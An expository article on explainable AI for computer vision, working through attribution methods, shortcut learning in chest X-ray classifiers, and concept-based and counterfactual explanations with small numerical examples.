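# Explaining the decisions of vision AI and judging whether they are fit and safe for real use

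## What is an explanation of an image decision, and what makes the decision fit for its task?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of methods for finding out why a machine-learning model produced a given output. In computer vision, the model takes an image and gives an answer about it, such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, whether the object ahead of a car is a pedestrian, or where the corners of a runway are. A training algorithm sets the model's internal numbers from labelled examples, without a programmer writing the rule that leads from image to answer, so even the people who built an accurate model may not know which properties of the image its answers depend on. Explanation methods try to identify those properties. Whether the model is fit for its job also depends on the intended task (what the system has to decide, for whom and with what consequences) and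 the operating conditions (the range of scenes, equipment, people and environments in which it has to work).

### From pixels to a decision

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, holds 150,528 of them: a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel. The simplest classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write the score of class $c$ in such a model as

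$$S_c = \sum_i w_c^{(i)} x^{(i)}$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th input value and $w_c^{(i)}$ its weight for that class. This model needs no separate explanation, since each product is exactly what that input contributed to the score. It is also close to useless on photographs: a dog that moves ten pixels to the left falls on different weights.

A deep neural network also computes its final score as a weighted sum, but of features instead of pixels. Features are numbers computed through many layers, each working from the numbers in the layer below, with a non-linear step in between. Each feature can depend on a large part of the image in a way that no short formula captures. The pneumonia network in Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, had 6,963,081 adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers to reduce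 errors on the labels, and ordinary training doesn't restrict which pixels the network uses to do this.

A standard formula turns the scores into figures between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

These scores look like probabilities, but a model can give a wrong answer a high score, as Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) warn radiologists in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*. The scores become decisions when someone picks a threshold above which the system raises an alarm. Zech and colleagues chose thresholds that would catch 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening programme might. On 3,807 radiographs from Indiana, of which 39 showed pneumonia, a network from two other hospital systems found 38 of the 39 but also flagged 77% of the rest. A higher threshold would have produced different decisions from the same scores, so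 explaining a score does not fully explain the decision.

Three kinds of model matter here. The first, the convolutional neural network, slides small grids of weights across the image, so a pattern produces much the same response wherever it appears. According to the early studies summarised by Aysel and colleagues, early layers respond to edges and lines, later ones to textures, and the layers just before the output to parts of objects.

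A vision transformer cuts the image into patches. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) trained one to locate runway corners. Their model divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 patches and represents each as a list of 384 numbers. An operation called attention then mixes information between patches, so distant parts of the image can affect one another early on.

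A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. It typically joins an image encoder, often a vision transformer, to a language model that generates the answer piece by piece. When a user asks such a model for its reasons, it gives fluent ones, but Durak and colleagues caution that these may be rationalisations after the fact.

### What an explanation claims

The most common explanation of an image decision is a set of attributions, which are numbers giving each pixel's or region's share in the model's output. A heatmap shows these numbers as colours over the image. Other methods search inside the model for concepts, which are properties that people can name, such as "striped" or "fluid in the lung". Others produce a counterfactual image, a minimally changed version of the original for which the model gives a different answer. Each of these explanations is a claim about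 the model that can be false.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on keeping the two separate in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Their paper is about language models, but their reason applies equally to images. People can judge only plausibility by looking at an explanation. To judge faithfulness, they would have to know already how the model works, and then they would not need the explanation. A heatmap that highlights a tumour looks right to a radiologist even if the model's answer depended on something else.

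Explanations can improve users' performance without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make fewer mistakes, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness in other ways. They cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so each test relies on a proxy with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating such tests as an open problem for language models.

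Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the model answered "pneumonia" for this X-ray. A global explanation covers the model as a whole, such as how strongly its pneumonia score depends on fluid in the lung across thousands of patients. Even a perfectly faithful local explanation may reveal little about how the model will decide on the next image.

The other main division is between post hoc explanations, which are produced for a finished model, and built-in explanations, which come from a model whose structure is meant to expose its own reasoning. For example, a model may compare parts of a new image with stored examples and base its answer on the resemblance. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that high-stakes applications should use only the built-in kind. A post hoc explanation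 that matched the model completely would be the model itself, so any simpler one must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases and users cannot tell which, they have little reason to trust it in any of them.

Jacovi and Goldberg also start from the premise that an explanation simplifies and so loses information, but they conclude that faithfulness comes in degrees. A method may be faithful enough for a particular model, task or range of inputs. They add that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs testing. Researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on this. The point applies to some extent in vision, where a readable final step often depends on learned features that remain opaque.

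Aysel and colleagues report that building explanations into a deep network typically reduces its performance somewhat, while Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. Her argument is strongest for tabular data with meaningful variables, and she grants that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

Even a faithful heatmap shows which pixels mattered to a decision but not what the model computed from them. Rudin reproduces one photograph of a dog with two heatmaps, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and the two look essentially the same.

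### Used evidence, proper evidence and safe use

Someone who presents a heatmap with a bright patch over the lung may be claiming that the model used this evidence, that the evidence is appropriate for the task, or that the system is safe in use. Each claim needs separate support, but it is easy to infer one from another because all three are true of a good system.

In pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" also show a tube. Zech and colleagues point out that a network may learn to detect the tube, which is easier to find than the condition. A faithful heatmap would then mark the tube, correctly showing what the network used. But if the task is to find untreated cases in an emergency department, the tube is the wrong evidence because the patients who most need the diagnosis do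 not have one yet. A cue that predicts the label in the collected data but is not evidence for it is called a shortcut. Testing the network at other hospitals may not expose this shortcut, since they use chest tubes too.

No explanation method is enough on its own to judge whether a decision is proper. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that these methods describe how a model arrives at an output but do not give good reasons for accepting it. Someone who knows the task has to compare the evidence the model used with the evidence that should count.

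A system can rely on the right evidence and still be unsafe. A landing system should rely on runway edges and markings, not on incidental features such as haze or colour tone. But the runway may be less than ten pixels wide in the camera image, and Valentin and colleagues note that an error of more than two pixels can throw the estimated position off by hundreds of metres. A network that relies only on the edges could therefore be dangerous if it makes a three-pixel error, and a heatmap centred on the runway would not reveal it.

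*EviSafe* (2026), a safety evaluation of vision-language models, reports that a model can describe the relevant evidence under a structured prompt and still fail to act safely in an ordinary interaction. Safety also depends on what people do with the output and what happens after an error. Engineers therefore make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

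### A classifier that reads the hospital marker

Even when a classifier does well on tests, we still need to ask what evidence it uses. Suppose a developer tests a pneumonia classifier on 1,000 X-rays, 500 from patients with the disease and 500 from healthy people. One hospital, which treats most of the severe cases, puts a small marker in the corner of its images. The marker appears on 95% of the diseased images and 5% of the healthy ones. The classifier has learned to use only the marker, and it answers "pneumonia" whenever the marker is present. At a new site, half of each group carries the marker.

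| | Test set, diseased | Test set, healthy | New site, diseased | New site, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker present, answer "pneumonia" | 475 | 25 | 250 | 250 |
| Marker absent, answer "healthy" | 25 | 475 | 250 | 250 |
| Correct answers | 475 | 475 | 250 | 250 |

The classifier labels 950 of the 1,000 test images correctly (95%), but only 500 of 1,000 at the new site (50%), the accuracy expected from coin flips.

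A second classifier might instead respond to the lungs and be right on 95% of images at both sites. It would have the same score as the marker classifier on the original test, and a million more images from the same source would leave them tied. The difference shows only when the 50 test images where marker and disease disagree are scored separately. The marker classifier gets all 50 wrong, while the lung classifier gets about 47 or 48 right, provided its errors are unrelated to the marker. But a developer would have to suspect the marker before splitting the results that way. A faithful heatmap, bright in the corner and dark over the lungs, could raise that suspicion, whereas a plausible but unfaithful one, bright over the lungs, would remove it.

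Even without an explanation, testing at the new site would have exposed the failure, but it would not have identified the cause. Developers also do not always have a site where the shortcut fails.

The numbers are invented, but the situation is realistic. In the X-rays that Zech and colleagues pooled from two hospital systems, ranking patients by hospital alone placed a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it about 86% of the time, counting ties as half. Models outside imaging can also reach similar scores using different evidence. McDermid and colleagues compared two networks that use intensive-care records to predict when a patient can come off a ventilator. The networks were 86.5% and 87.1% accurate, yet an attribution method gave age and gender almost no importance in one and noticeably more in the other. The comparison is only as reliable as the attribution method,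 but the accuracies alone would have given no reason to look for a difference.

### Who needs the explanation

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) that it makes little sense to call a system interpretable without naming the person who has to understand it, and the marker classifier supports this.

The model's developer needs to find and repair the fault. A single heatmap can provide a clue at most, so the developer also needs patterns across many images, access to the model's internals, and information about how the hospitals collected the data.

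The operator, here a radiologist reading one patient's X-ray, needs a local, immediate explanation. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A bright corner marker would help if the radiologist has time to notice it and knows what it means. A global report on the model's habits may help beforehand, but it is not enough to decide what to do about this patient.

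A safety assessor decides whether the hospital may use the system, and so needs evidence about the whole model across the operating conditions, including evidence that the explanation method is faithful. Tomsett and colleagues say that if the assessor later investigates an accident, an explanation regenerated after the event should also be identical to the one that accompanied the original decision. This can take considerable resources if the system keeps learning, because it may have changed since the decision.

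The patient whose pneumonia the system missed wants to know why, and whether there are grounds to challenge the decision. "Your X-ray had no marker in the corner" would accurately explain the decision but would not adequately justify it. The patient is also owed the reasons for training the classifier on those images and for approving it, which McDermid and colleagues argue can only come from the people who made those choices.

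## Which parts of the image did the model use?

An attribution method takes one number the model computed for an image and divides it among the pixels or regions. The number is usually a class score before it is converted to a value between 0 and 1, because the converted value also changes when another class's score changes. If the model is a plain weighted sum, the obvious share for each pixel is its weight times its value. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so the score can be divided in several defensible ways. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions and that a heatmap is hard to interpret unless its maker reports them.

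A small example makes the differences concrete. Suppose that three patches of an X-ray matter to a classifier: a lesion $a$, and two copies of a hospital marker, $b$ and $c$, in opposite corners. Each variable is 1 if the patch is present and 0 if a blank patch replaces it. The score is

$$f(a,b,c) = 2a + b + c - bc$$

The lesion adds 2 to the score. One marker adds 1, and the second copy adds nothing more because the term $-bc$ cancels it. The X-ray with everything present, $(1,1,1)$, scores 3. The baseline, $(0,0,0)$, is the image that stands for "nothing here" and scores 0. If the hospital sets its alarm at 2.5, the lesion alone would not trigger it, so a developer looking for shortcuts needs a heatmap that shows that the alarm depends on the marker.

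### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient of the score with respect to a pixel, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, measures how much the score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter while the rest of the image stayed the same. A forward pass through the network computes the score, and a backward pass then computes the gradient for all pixels at once. Many heatmaps show the gradient multiplied by the pixel value.

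In the example, the gradients are 2 for the lesion, $1-c$ for marker $b$ and $1-b$ for marker $c$. At $(1,1,1)$ they equal $(2, 0, 0)$, so the marker disappears from the heatmap. Either copy of the marker is enough on its own, so dimming one slightly has no effect while the other is there.

A single cue can also disappear from a gradient-based explanation if the score has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. At $x=1$, the feature has raised the score from 0 to 0.993, but the gradient is only 0.034.

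Gradients in deep networks also fluctuate a lot from one input to the next, which makes the heatmaps noisy. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the image, each with random noise added. This makes the heatmap cleaner, but it still doesn't show the marker. The gradient for $b$ is $1-c$, and because the added noise averages to zero, $c$ still averages 1 and the gradient averages 0.

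Integrated gradients uses a whole series of images instead of only the final one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline image $x'$ and change it in equal steps into the real image $x$. They compute the gradient at each step, average the results for each pixel, and multiply by the pixel's total change:

$$IG_i = \Delta_i \int_0^1 g_i(x' + \alpha\Delta)\,d\alpha, \qquad \Delta = x - x'$$

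where $g_i$ is the gradient of the score with respect to pixel $i$.

At stage $\alpha$ the example image is $(\alpha,\alpha,\alpha)$, and the gradient for $b$ is $1-\alpha$. This gradient starts at 1, when neither copy of the marker is visible, and falls to 0 as the other copy appears. Its average is 0.5, so the attributions are $(2, 0.5, 0.5)$, which include the marker again.

These attributions add up to 3, the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. This property, called completeness, holds for integrated gradients in general, so users can check the numerical approximation by comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference in scores. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to bring the sum within 5% of that difference. With 20 steps in the example, each marker gets 0.475 and the total is 2.95.

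The method explains a difference from the baseline, so a different baseline gives a different explanation. If the baseline is $(0,1,0)$, an image that already contains one marker, the score rises only from 1 to 3, entirely because of the lesion, and the attributions are $(2,0,0)$ again. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black baseline for images, but $\Delta_i$ is then zero for every black pixel, so those pixels get no attribution however much the model depends on them. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, which makes black an awkward baseline for explaining a diagnosis of pneumothorax. Sarpong and Commey recommend a blurred or average image instead, but either could contain traces of a marker.

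Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients with axioms, rules they thought any reasonable attribution should obey, and argued that the method was uniquely suited to them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others had since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves four new versions. Such theorems establish which rules the method obeys, but not whether those rules are the right ones for finding a hospital marker, and they leave the choice of baseline open.

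### Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

For a photograph of a cat and a dog, pixel-level gradient methods can produce nearly identical heatmaps for the two classes. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, get clearer separation by going back only as far as the last convolutional layer. That layer consists of feature maps $A^k$, small grids that record how strongly feature $k$ responds at each place. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ cells of each map to get a weight, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative totals to zero:

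$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The result shows coarsely which regions contain features that favour the class. For VGG and AlexNet, two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues discuss, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, and software stretches it over the image.

Suppose the last layer in the X-ray example has one map for lesions and one for markers, each with a cell for each of the three patches. The lesion map's gradients are 2, 0 and 0, so its weight is their average, 2/3. The marker map's gradients are all 0, so its weight is 0. Grad-CAM therefore gives $(0.67, 0, 0)$ and misses the marker for the same reason the plain gradient does.

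Because Grad-CAM averages gradients over cells, it can also highlight the wrong part of the image. If a map has two equally active cells but the score depends on only one of them, the gradients might be 1 and 0. Their average is 0.5, so Grad-CAM marks both cells equally. HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and marks only the cell that affects the score.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sends the score itself backwards through the network. The output neuron starts with relevance equal to the score, and each neuron passes its relevance to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

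$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $j$. The basic rule traces how the score flowed through this particular network. It keeps the total relevance the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevances add up to the score. People add a small constant to keep the denominator away from zero, and they often use different rules at different depths because this has produced more faithful maps in experiments.

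LRP's weakness is that it can give different heatmaps for two networks that compute the same function. When each patch is either fully present or blank, $b + c - bc$ is just the larger of $b$ and $c$. One network might compute that as $b + \max(0, c-b)$ and another as $c + \max(0, b-c)$, which are equal for every input. But with both markers present the $\max$ term is 0, so LRP gives $(2,1,0)$ for one network and $(2,0,1)$ for the other. Each heatmap reveals one copy of the marker and suggests that the other doesn't matter. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the random starting point alone may determine which of two equivalent networks training produces.

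### Changing the image and watching the score

Gradients and LRP require access to the model's internals. A hospital that buys a classifier may only be able to submit images and read the scores. It can still alter parts of an image and see how the scores change.

Occlusion covers one patch $p$ at a time with a neutral value and records the drop:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } p)$$

Occlusion measures how the score changes when one patch is covered. Unlike the gradient, it can detect a single cue whose score has levelled off, because it removes the whole cue. It still misses redundant cues. Covering $b$ leaves the score at 3 because $c$ remains, and the result is again $(2,0,0)$. Covering both markers together lowers the score by 1, but nobody knows in advance which patches belong together. An image of 256 patches has 32,640 pairs, and even testing them all would not be enough if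 three corners carried markers instead of two.

Random masking hides many parts at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, draw a small grid of zeros and ones, enlarge it with soft edges to the size of the image, shift it by a random amount and multiply the image by it. They run the model on many such masked images and average the masks, giving more weight to those that left a high score:

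$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_n)\,M_n(\lambda)$$

where $M_n(\lambda)$ is the value of mask $n$ at pixel $\lambda$. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, apart from the soft edges, this is simply the model's average output when the pixel stays visible.

If each patch in the X-ray example has an even chance of staying, the averages are 2.75 for the lesion and 2 for each marker. Each marker shows up because some masks hide the other one. A patch of plain background would get 1.75, the average over all masks, so these numbers are not contributions, and a reader has to compare them with 1.75 instead of zero.

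RISE can help explain a model's mistakes. Given a photo of sheep, one network also assigned some probability to "cow", and the RISE heatmap for "cow" was concentrated on the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suspected that the training photos contained few black sheep, though the heatmap itself doesn't show this.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also works from masked copies but fits a simple model to the results. For images it first divides the picture into superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels that look alike. It hides random selections of them, records the scores, and finds a weighted sum $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ that predicts those scores from which superpixels are present. Formally, it minimises

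$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $x_z$ is the masked image, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated answers. The coefficients $\phi_i$ are the attributions.

Whether LIME gives the markers nonzero coefficients depends on the weighting. With equal weight on all eight combinations of the three patches, and no penalty, the best fit is $0.25 + 2a + 0.5b + 0.5c$. If nearly all the weight goes to copies with at most one patch missing, the coefficients become $(2,0,0)$, as with occlusion. A strong penalty could also remove the markers from the fit, since the lesion explains most of the variation. The result also depends on how the image is divided into superpixels. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that superpixels may not capture the correct regions, and if one covers both a marker and part of a shoulder,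 LIME cannot separate their effects.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, considers every order in which the parts of the image could be added to the baseline. The attribution for part $i$ is its average effect when it arrives:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ parts and $v(S)$ is the score with only the parts in $S$ present. Three patches have six orders. Marker $b$ comes before $c$ in three of them and adds 1, and it comes after $c$ in the other three and adds 0. Its average is 0.5, and the full result is $(2, 0.5, 0.5)$, the same as for integrated gradients.

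Integrated gradients and the Shapley value do not always agree. If a score equals the smaller of two features, with values 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the feature with value 1, because it limits the score along the whole path from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each feature half the credit, because neither raises the score alone. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

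Computing exact Shapley values requires the score for all $2^d$ combinations, which is generally impractical beyond about 20 parts. SHAP is a family of methods for computing or approximating them. Its general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but it weights the combinations so that the coefficients would equal the Shapley values if it used every combination.

Users of SHAP also have to decide what it means for part of an image to be "absent". They can replace the missing parts with baseline values, which produces X-rays unlike any the model was trained on, or average over realistic images that match the visible parts. Averaging can credit something the model doesn't use. Suppose a shadow appears in the data exactly when a lesion does. Revealing the shadow then raises the expected score as much as revealing the lesion, so both get the same share of the credit even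 if the model never uses the shadow. Replacement is the better choice for finding out what a model uses, provided the odd images don't distort the result.

That caveat applies to every method in this group. A grey square hides part of the image, but it also adds a shape and edges that the model can respond to. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may classify an oval piece of photograph on a plain canvas as a balloon. The value used to replace the hidden pixels also affects many tests of whether a heatmap is faithful.

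| Method | Access needed | Cost for one image | Result for $(a,b,c)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gradients | One forward and one backward pass | $(2,0,0)$ |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Usually 20–300 forward and backward passes | $(2,0.5,0.5)$ |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and their gradients | One forward and a partial backward pass | $(0.67,0,0)$ |
| LRP | All weights and activations | One forward and one backward pass | $(2,1,0)$ or $(2,0,1)$ |
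| Occlusion | Scores only | One forward pass per patch | $(2,0,0)$ |
| RISE | Scores only | One forward pass per mask | $(2.75,2,2)$; 1.75 means no effect |
| LIME | Scores only | One forward pass per sample, plus the fit | From $(2,0,0)$ to $(2,0.5,0.5)$ |
| Shapley, exact | Scores only | $2^d$ forward passes | $(2,0.5,0.5)$ |

All of these results are calculated correctly. Removing one marker would not change the score, even though the markers together account for 1 of the 3 points.

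Such disagreements are common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Explainability in AI-Based Applications* (Grobrügge, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) reported significant disagreement for a vision transformer and advised using diverse methods. Using diverse methods is sensible if the user knows what each one measures. Taking a majority vote would be a mistake, because in the example the gradient, Grad-CAM and occlusion all rate the marker as irrelevant due to a shared blind spot. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only when the methods use the same baseline, meaning of "absent" and way of moving between images.

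### Why attention is not enough

Vision transformers seem to come with heatmaps already inside them. In an attention step, each patch collects information from the others according to

$$y_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the information that patch $j$ offers and $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share that patch $i$ takes from it. Many of these models have an extra "summary" position that collects information from all the patches and feeds the final classifier. It is tempting to display its attention weights as an explanation.

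An attention weight measures how much of a patch's information the model mixes in, but not how that information affects the class score. Suppose the summary position gives a weight of 0.8 to a patch of background and 0.2 to the lesion. The background's information has no effect on the class score, while the lesion's would add 10 at full weight. The lesion then contributes $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ and the background $0.8 \times 0 = 0$, but the attention map is four times brighter over the background. The map is also the same whichever class the user asks about.

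Information also travels by routes other than attention. Each layer adds its result to a copy of its input, and further computations follow the attention step. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly objected that information in language networks can bypass the attention mechanism. Experiments have also found that quite different sets of attention weights can lead to nearly the same prediction.

Attention rollout tries to account for depth by combining the attention matrices $A^{(\ell)}$ of all $L$ layers:

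$$\tilde{A} = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(\ell)} + I\big)$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the copy that bypasses each attention step. Rollout tracks the mixing through the whole network, but it still doesn't account for what the patches contribute. In the one-layer example, rollout halves both weights, so the background is still four times brighter.

Relevance propagation for transformers starts from the class score instead and carries it back through the attention steps and the other computations. At the point where a layer adds its result to the copy of its input, the relevance splits in proportion to the two amounts. The ordinary LRP rule handles the fully connected parts. For the attention step, the simplest approach is to treat the weights $A_{ij}$ as fixed, which turns the step into a weighted sum:

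$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{A_{ij} v_j}{\sum_{j'} A_{ij'} v_{j'}}\,R_i$$

The rule applies separately to each number in a patch's list. At the bottom of the network, we add up the relevance across each patch's list to get its total. In the two-patch example, the lesion correctly receives 2 and the background 0.

The weights also depend on the image, so treating them as fixed leaves out part of the image's effect on the output. A hospital marker might contribute no information itself but still make the model attend to one part of the lung instead of another. With the weights fixed, that marker gets no relevance. Other versions also send relevance through the weights, but they then have to divide a product between its two factors, and as with $bc$, there is no obvious way to do that.

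### Scoring regions together

In the X-ray example, even $(2, 0.5, 0.5)$ doesn't fully describe the model. A model with the score $2a + 0.5b + 0.5c$ would get the same attributions, although removing one of its markers would change its score. To distinguish the two models, a method has to score sets of regions.

The Harsanyi dividend does this by measuring what a set $T$ adds beyond the effects of all the smaller sets inside it:

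$$d(T) = \sum_{S\subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S)$$

For the original score, the dividends are 2 for the lesion, 1 for each marker alone, and $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$ for the pair. The negative value shows that the two markers duplicate each other. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its set, so each marker gets $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, which doesn't reveal the duplication. For the model with $0.5b + 0.5c$, the pair's dividend would be 0.

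Each additional region doubles the number of possible sets, so methods for images can examine only a small selection of them. Archipelago works with superpixels, and MoXI inserts and deletes patches so that computation grows roughly with the square of their number. In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) try to work with pixels. They use the Hessian, the table of second derivatives $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i \partial x_j$, which shows how changing one pixel alters the effect of another. Starting from the pixel with the highest integrated gradient in a segment of the image, they add pixels that interact strongly with it until the set reaches a maximum size. They repeat this to obtain five sets, then score each set by changing its pixels together and averaging the response along the path from the baseline to the image.

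Mehrotra and colleagues report sparser and more faithful heatmaps than earlier interaction methods produce, for four families of convolutional networks on general photographs and pictures of birds. Their procedure could still miss the duplicate marker. The Hessian entry for $b$ and $c$ is $-1$, and the published rule keeps a pair only if its entry exceeds a threshold, so a positive threshold would exclude this pair. The method is also biased toward joining pixels within one segment, whereas the markers are in opposite corners. Even if it found the pair, its scores are never negative, so they could not show that one copy makes the other unnecessary. A developer who already suspects the markers would do better to cover both and rerun the model.

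### What a location leaves out

If a heatmap highlights both markers, the model may be responding to the shape of a letter, its brightness, or the presence of any text. The heatmap would look the same in all three cases, much like Rudin's two maps of the dog, but the classifier could behave differently in each case at a hospital that prints a different letter.

Selvaraju and colleagues noticed that their Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" covered the cat but left unclear why the network had chosen that kind of cat. They combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, and the sharper picture highlighted the stripes, ears and eyes. We can still only infer that the network used the stripes as stripes. Guided backpropagation is weak evidence for that inference because it can produce much the same picture after someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers.

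More detailed maps sometimes allow a better guess about which feature the model used. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades eye disease, the edges of the lesions had positive attributions and the interiors had negative ones, so they concluded that the network was focusing on the boundary. This pattern supports their conclusion better than a single bright blob would, but the network could have been using the edge's sharpness, colour or outline.

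A cue that has no particular location is harder still to see. Suppose that one hospital's camera gives every photograph a slight yellow cast, and that the model can recognise the cast from any one of 256 patches. This is the marker example with 256 copies instead of two:

$$f = 2a + 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{256}(1-b_i)$$

For two copies, the part after $2a$ equals $b + c - bc$. The gradient and single-patch occlusion now give 0 for the cast in every patch. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give each patch $1/256$, or about 0.004, while the lesion gets 2. The cast accounts for a third of the score but is invisible on a colour scale that runs up to 2. Adding up these values over the whole background would recover the missing point, but it would not show that the cause is a colour. Finding that out requires correcting the colour of the entire photograph and running the model again.

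## What did the model recognise, and what change would alter its answer?

Concept methods search inside the network for the property the model recognised in the area a heatmap marks. With counterfactual images, someone compares two versions of a photograph that get different answers and describes what changed, without looking inside the network.

### A direction that stands for "striped"

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. To find the direction for "striped", a researcher collects images with and without stripes, runs them through the network and records their points at one layer. A linear classifier then learns a flat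 boundary between the two groups. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side.

The next question is whether the class score rises in that direction. If $z$ is the point for one image and $h$ is the rest of the network, from this layer up to the score for "zebra", the derivative along $v$ is

$$S(z) = \nabla h(z) \cdot v$$

Suppose the layer has only two numbers, the gradient is $(2, -1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then $S = 2 \times 0.6 - 1 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. $S$ is positive, so the concept raises the score. Moving the point by 0.1 towards "striped" would add about 0.04.

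TCAV repeats the calculation for every image of the class and counts the share with a positive derivative. If 170 of 200 zebra photographs have one, the TCAV score is 0.85. The score doesn't depend on the size of the derivatives. If the 170 positive derivatives were all 0.01 and the other 30 were $-2$, it would still be 0.85, although the average derivative would be about $-0.29$. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper about attacks on concept-based tools, describes a variant that uses the average instead. It also describes a relative version, in which the negative examples show another concept, such as dots, so that the direction separates stripes from dots.

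In a space with many dimensions, a linear classifier can find a boundary between almost any two small groups of images, even random ones. The procedure therefore produces a vector whether or not it means anything. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* proposes training the vector several times and using a t-test to check whether the resulting TCAV scores differ from 0.5. This catches vectors that are mostly noise, but not a vector that stands for the wrong thing every time, as might happen if all the striped examples were pictures of fabric.

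TCAV relies on the gradient, so it too can miss a concept that has already raised the score. Suppose a layer holds one number for each patch in the X-ray example, so the score is still $2a + b + c - bc$, and the concept "marker" has the direction $(0, 0.71, 0.71)$. An X-ray with the lesion and both markers has the gradient $(2,0,0)$, so its derivative along this direction is 0. With the lesion and no marker, the gradient is $(2,1,1)$ and the derivative is 1.42. A set of X-rays that all carried both markers would therefore get a TCAV score of 0, and a set with no markers would get 1. This happens because the derivative measures only whether more of the concept would raise the score.

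In *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) decided against using TCAV for medical images because of several doubts about its validity, including whether one vector represents a concept well.

### Models that have to go through concepts

A concept bottleneck model has the concepts built in. DeGrave compares it to a physician who notes that a lesion is asymmetrical and has several colours, and then infers melanoma. The model also works in two steps:

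$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = q(\hat{c})$$

A neural network $g$ estimates a fixed list of concepts from the image $x$. A simple model $q$, such as a logistic regression, computes the diagnosis from those estimates alone. Its weights show how much each concept affects the diagnosis. A dermatologist who disagrees with an estimate can correct it and see how the diagnosis changes.

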